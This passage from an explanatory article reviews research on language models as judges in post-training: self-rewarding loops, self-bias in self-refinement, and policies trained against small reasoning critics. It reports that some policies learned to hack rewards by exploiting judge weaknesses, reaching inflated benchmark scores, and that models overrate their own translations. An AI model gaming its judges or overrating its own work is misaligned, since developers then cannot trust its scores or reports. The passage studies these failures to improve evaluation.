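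π(y | x) × exp(log π(y | x)/β) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, each round squares the odds between two answers. If one answer starts 1.5 times as likely as another, it becomes 2.25 times as likely after one round, about 5 times after two and about 26 times after three. The calculation doesn't depend on quality, so the loop helps only if the model already tends to give better answers higher probability. If it prefers a wrong answer, each round strengthens that preference. A model that writes out its scores, as in the 2024 experiment, would follow this pattern only to the extent that its scores track the probabilities it gives the answers.

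Developers of later versions have tried to improve the judge along with the policy. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the hope that each round makes the model a better judge and so gives the next round better training data. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies self-rewarding to individual reasoning steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, warns that a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. In one response, Meta-Rewarding, the model also judges its own verdicts and learns from the result. That could correct careless scoring, but a preference the model has when answering, judging and reviewing its verdicts would probably survive.

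### Scores that rise while quality does not

Growing bias is easier to measure in self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own answer while its weights stay fixed. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Pride and Prejudice* with six models, including GPT-4 and an early Gemini. In their translation test, a model translated a sentence, marked the errors in its translation and wrote a new version, which it kept only if it gave that version a higher score. A perfect translation scored 0. The model deducted one point for each minor error and five for each major error, down to a minimum of −25.

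Bias here is the model's score for its own translation minus an independent reference score, averaged over all translations. A second measure, distance skewness, ranges from 0, when overestimates and underestimates are symmetrical, to 1, when all the errors are equal and in the same direction. For Yoruba-to-English translations, a graduate student supplied the reference scores for 50 examples before refinement and 50 after ten rounds.

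| Model | Bias before refinement | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The human scores did not measurably improve for any of the three models, so the bias grew because the models gave themselves higher scores. In one example, the correct translation was about mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote about rats that had developed diabetes. The mistake remained after two rounds of rewriting. GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

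Xu and colleagues call this self-bias, but they do not compare how a model scores its own translations with how it scores equally bad ones by other models. A model that reads Yoruba poorly would overrate almost any fluent translation. They come closer to separating self-preference from general overrating in another test, where GPT-4 and Gemini scored a different system's translations before and after paraphrasing them. Both models underrated the originals, but their bias was higher for their own paraphrases.

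The same paper simulates the selection step of self-rewarding training. Three open-weight models each produced several translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest. With Llama 2 7B, the bias rose from 8.75 points with a single translation to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. Random scoring errors alone could produce this increase. If all the translations are equally good and the scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of six points, the highest of four scores will be about 6.2 points too high on average, and the highest of 32 about 12.4. The actual increases were 5.4 and 12.2.

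A judge's random errors would partly average out in training, because they favour different features in different answers. A systematic error, such as overrating fluent translations, favours the same feature each time, so the policy can learn to produce it.

When a separate scoring model accurately marked the errors, the translations improved over successive rounds, and GPT-4 corrected its mistake about the mice. But the scoring model had access to the correct translation, so the result is stronger evidence that a reliable reference helps than that a second opinion does.

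### Small judges that learn from a large one

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested much stronger training pressure with newer models. They mainly asked whether a critic that reasons before scoring trains better policies on tasks without checkable answers.

GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, served as the standard of quality. It scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples for smaller Qwen3 judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-oss-120B's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that fell as the squared difference between their score and GPT-oss-120B's grew.

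These small judges then acted as critics for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The policies were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges had not seen. GPT-oss-120B then scored the trained policies on 1,000 further prompts.

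All the policies eventually earned nearly the highest possible reward from their own critics. For policies trained with non-reasoning critics, the scores GPT-oss-120B gave rose at first and then fell sharply, the usual sign of reward hacking. Larger critics delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented the fall. For policies trained with reasoning critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-oss-120B's scores kept rising.

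The critics' accuracy before training did not predict this difference. The table gives their agreement with GPT-oss-120B on ordinary answers, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Critic | Agreement with GPT-oss-120B | GPT-oss-120B's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with checklists from GPT-oss-120B | 89.7 | Reward hacking again |
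| Qwen3-4B, learned GPT-oss-120B's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, learned GPT-oss-120B's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Reward hacking again |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with GPT-oss-120B slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, yet policies trained against it scored far better with GPT-oss-120B. Agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a judge will score the unusual answers that a policy discovers during long training. Reasoning alone was not enough, because training against reasoning judges that had never imitated GPT-oss-120B's reasoning led to the same reward hacking. Shorter reasoning by the judge also led to weaker policies than full-length reasoning.

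### High scores from exploited weaknesses

Liu and colleagues then tested the Llama policies on Arena-Hard version 2, using GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, as judge. GPT-4.1 compared two answers at a time. The first Llama policy had trained against a critic that scored answers one at a time, and a second had trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning critic that compared pairs. The adjusted scores in the table correct for length and formatting.

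| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Hard prompts, adjusted | Creative writing, unadjusted | Hard prompts, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise critic | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single-answer critic | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% | 66.9% | 40.7% |

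Liu and colleagues read the policies' outputs and found that both had achieved their scores by exploiting weaknesses in the judges. The policy with the single-answer critic did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. So the scores are not good evidence that a small model from 2024 had matched o3, then one of the strongest reasoning models. The judging prompt had already told GPT-oss-120B to mark down answers designed to win a high score, and several stronger versions of that instruction failed to solve the problem.

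Adjusting for length and formatting didn't reveal it either. The adjustment lowered the pairwise policy's score on creative writing from 99.2% to 90.8%, which was still second only to o3's. Such corrections remove biases their designers already know about, but a policy can learn to exploit others during training.

The paper describes reasoning judges as more effective because policies trained against them score well with GPT-oss-120B. That is true by the experiment's standard, but those scores stopped measuring quality once the policies learned to exploit them. GPT-oss-120B caught the failures that came from training against non-reasoning judges, but rewarded the ones that came from training against reasoning judges. The rewarded failures would be more dangerous for a developer who relied on its scores.

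### Judge-specific and shared errors

The two outcomes call for a distinction between errors that belong to one judge and errors that several judges share. In the earlier formula, the judge's bonus then splits into a part that the critic and the evaluator both give and a part that only one of them gives. The gain that judge J measures is then

change in quality + change in the shared bonus + change in J's own bonus.

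Subtracting the evaluator's gain from the critic's removes the first two terms. If the judges disagree, then, one judge's own bonus has changed, but when they agree, the gain could come from either better quality or a larger shared bonus. Three invented policies, each with a 10-point gain according to its critic, illustrate the problem.

| What training changed | Critic's gain | Second judge's gain | Real gain |
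|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| The critic's own bonus | 10 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| The shared bonus | 10 points | 10 points | 0 points |

The second judge's scores expose the second policy but are identical for the first and third. A fall in a second judge's score is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than a rise is of improvement. However, a score can also fall because the evaluator's own bonus has fallen. A policy trained to write at length for its critic would score worse with an evaluator that penalizes length, even if the content had improved.

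Training will tend to increase whichever of these sources of reward is easiest to increase. When the critic closely resembles the evaluator, more of that reward will come from errors they share. This probably happened with the reasoning critics, which learned from the reasoning of the evaluator, GPT-oss-120B, and may have acquired its weaknesses along with its standards. The judges that learned to reason without imitating GPT-oss-120B failed, which fits this explanation, although they were also somewhat less accurate.

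The experiment gives weaker evidence about unrelated evaluators, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-oss-120B are both OpenAI models and the weakness they share could come from their family. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 because its results are easier to reproduce. Having Gemini score the same outputs would take little effort and be informative. Even within the OpenAI family, the exploitation did not always transfer to GPT-4.1, since the policies built on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did less well with it than the Llama policy did.

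Still, judges from different developers often make the same errors, as the panel experiments found, so using an evaluator from another family reduces the risk of a shared weakness but doesn't eliminate it. Human ratings, like those in Google's comparison of AI and human feedback, can expose weaknesses that people don't share, and so can tasks with checkable answers. In this case, reading a sample of the outputs was enough to expose the weakness.

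### Evaluators from another family in current practice

Some researchers now use models from different families for each role. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, trained three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. One learned only from whether its verdicts were correct, and the other two learned from human annotators' written reasons for their preferences. GLM-4.5-Air wrote eight answers to each creative-writing prompt in Arena-Hard version 2, and each judge picked one through a knockout tournament. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the chosen answers with the benchmark's reference answers.

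The first judge's choices had a win rate of 55.6%, and the other two judges' choices had win rates of 61.2% and 63.2%. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about six points, and the difference between the last two could easily be chance. Claude is not from the judges' family, so a preference peculiar to Qwen models probably doesn't explain the improvement over the first judge.

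Hong and colleagues used selection because training a separate policy with each judge would have taken much more compute. Selection is also a less demanding test, because a judge that picks one of eight answers can only choose from what the model already writes, whereas long training can lead a policy to answers it would almost never have written before. In the experiment with reasoning critics, GPT-oss-120B's scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster, which suggests that the policies needed long training to find the weakness.

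*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, includes full policy training and a wider set of checks. The policy and its critic both started as copies of Qwen3-8B. The critic read a group of the policy's answers and wrote a checklist to distinguish between them, and another Qwen3 model applied the checklist. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the evaluator, the policy's win rate rose from 38.5% to 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 9.0% to 21.0% on Arena-Hard version 2. The same policies also showed gains when GPT-4.1 scored them.

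Judges from two other model families agreed, so a preference peculiar to Qwen models is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The policy also improved in mathematics, science and programming, where scores did not depend on a judge's preferences. This is good evidence that training improved the model, but it can't show how much of the 28.6-point rise on AlpacaEval reflects better answers.

The researchers also used the method to train a larger model for the AI answers in WeChat's search service. In a live comparison with the previous model, people searched more, stayed longer and responded positively more often, but the researchers withheld the figures for commercial reasons. This comparison uses no language-model judges, but it measures engagement, and people may spend more time with a longer or more attractive answer even if it isn't more accurate.
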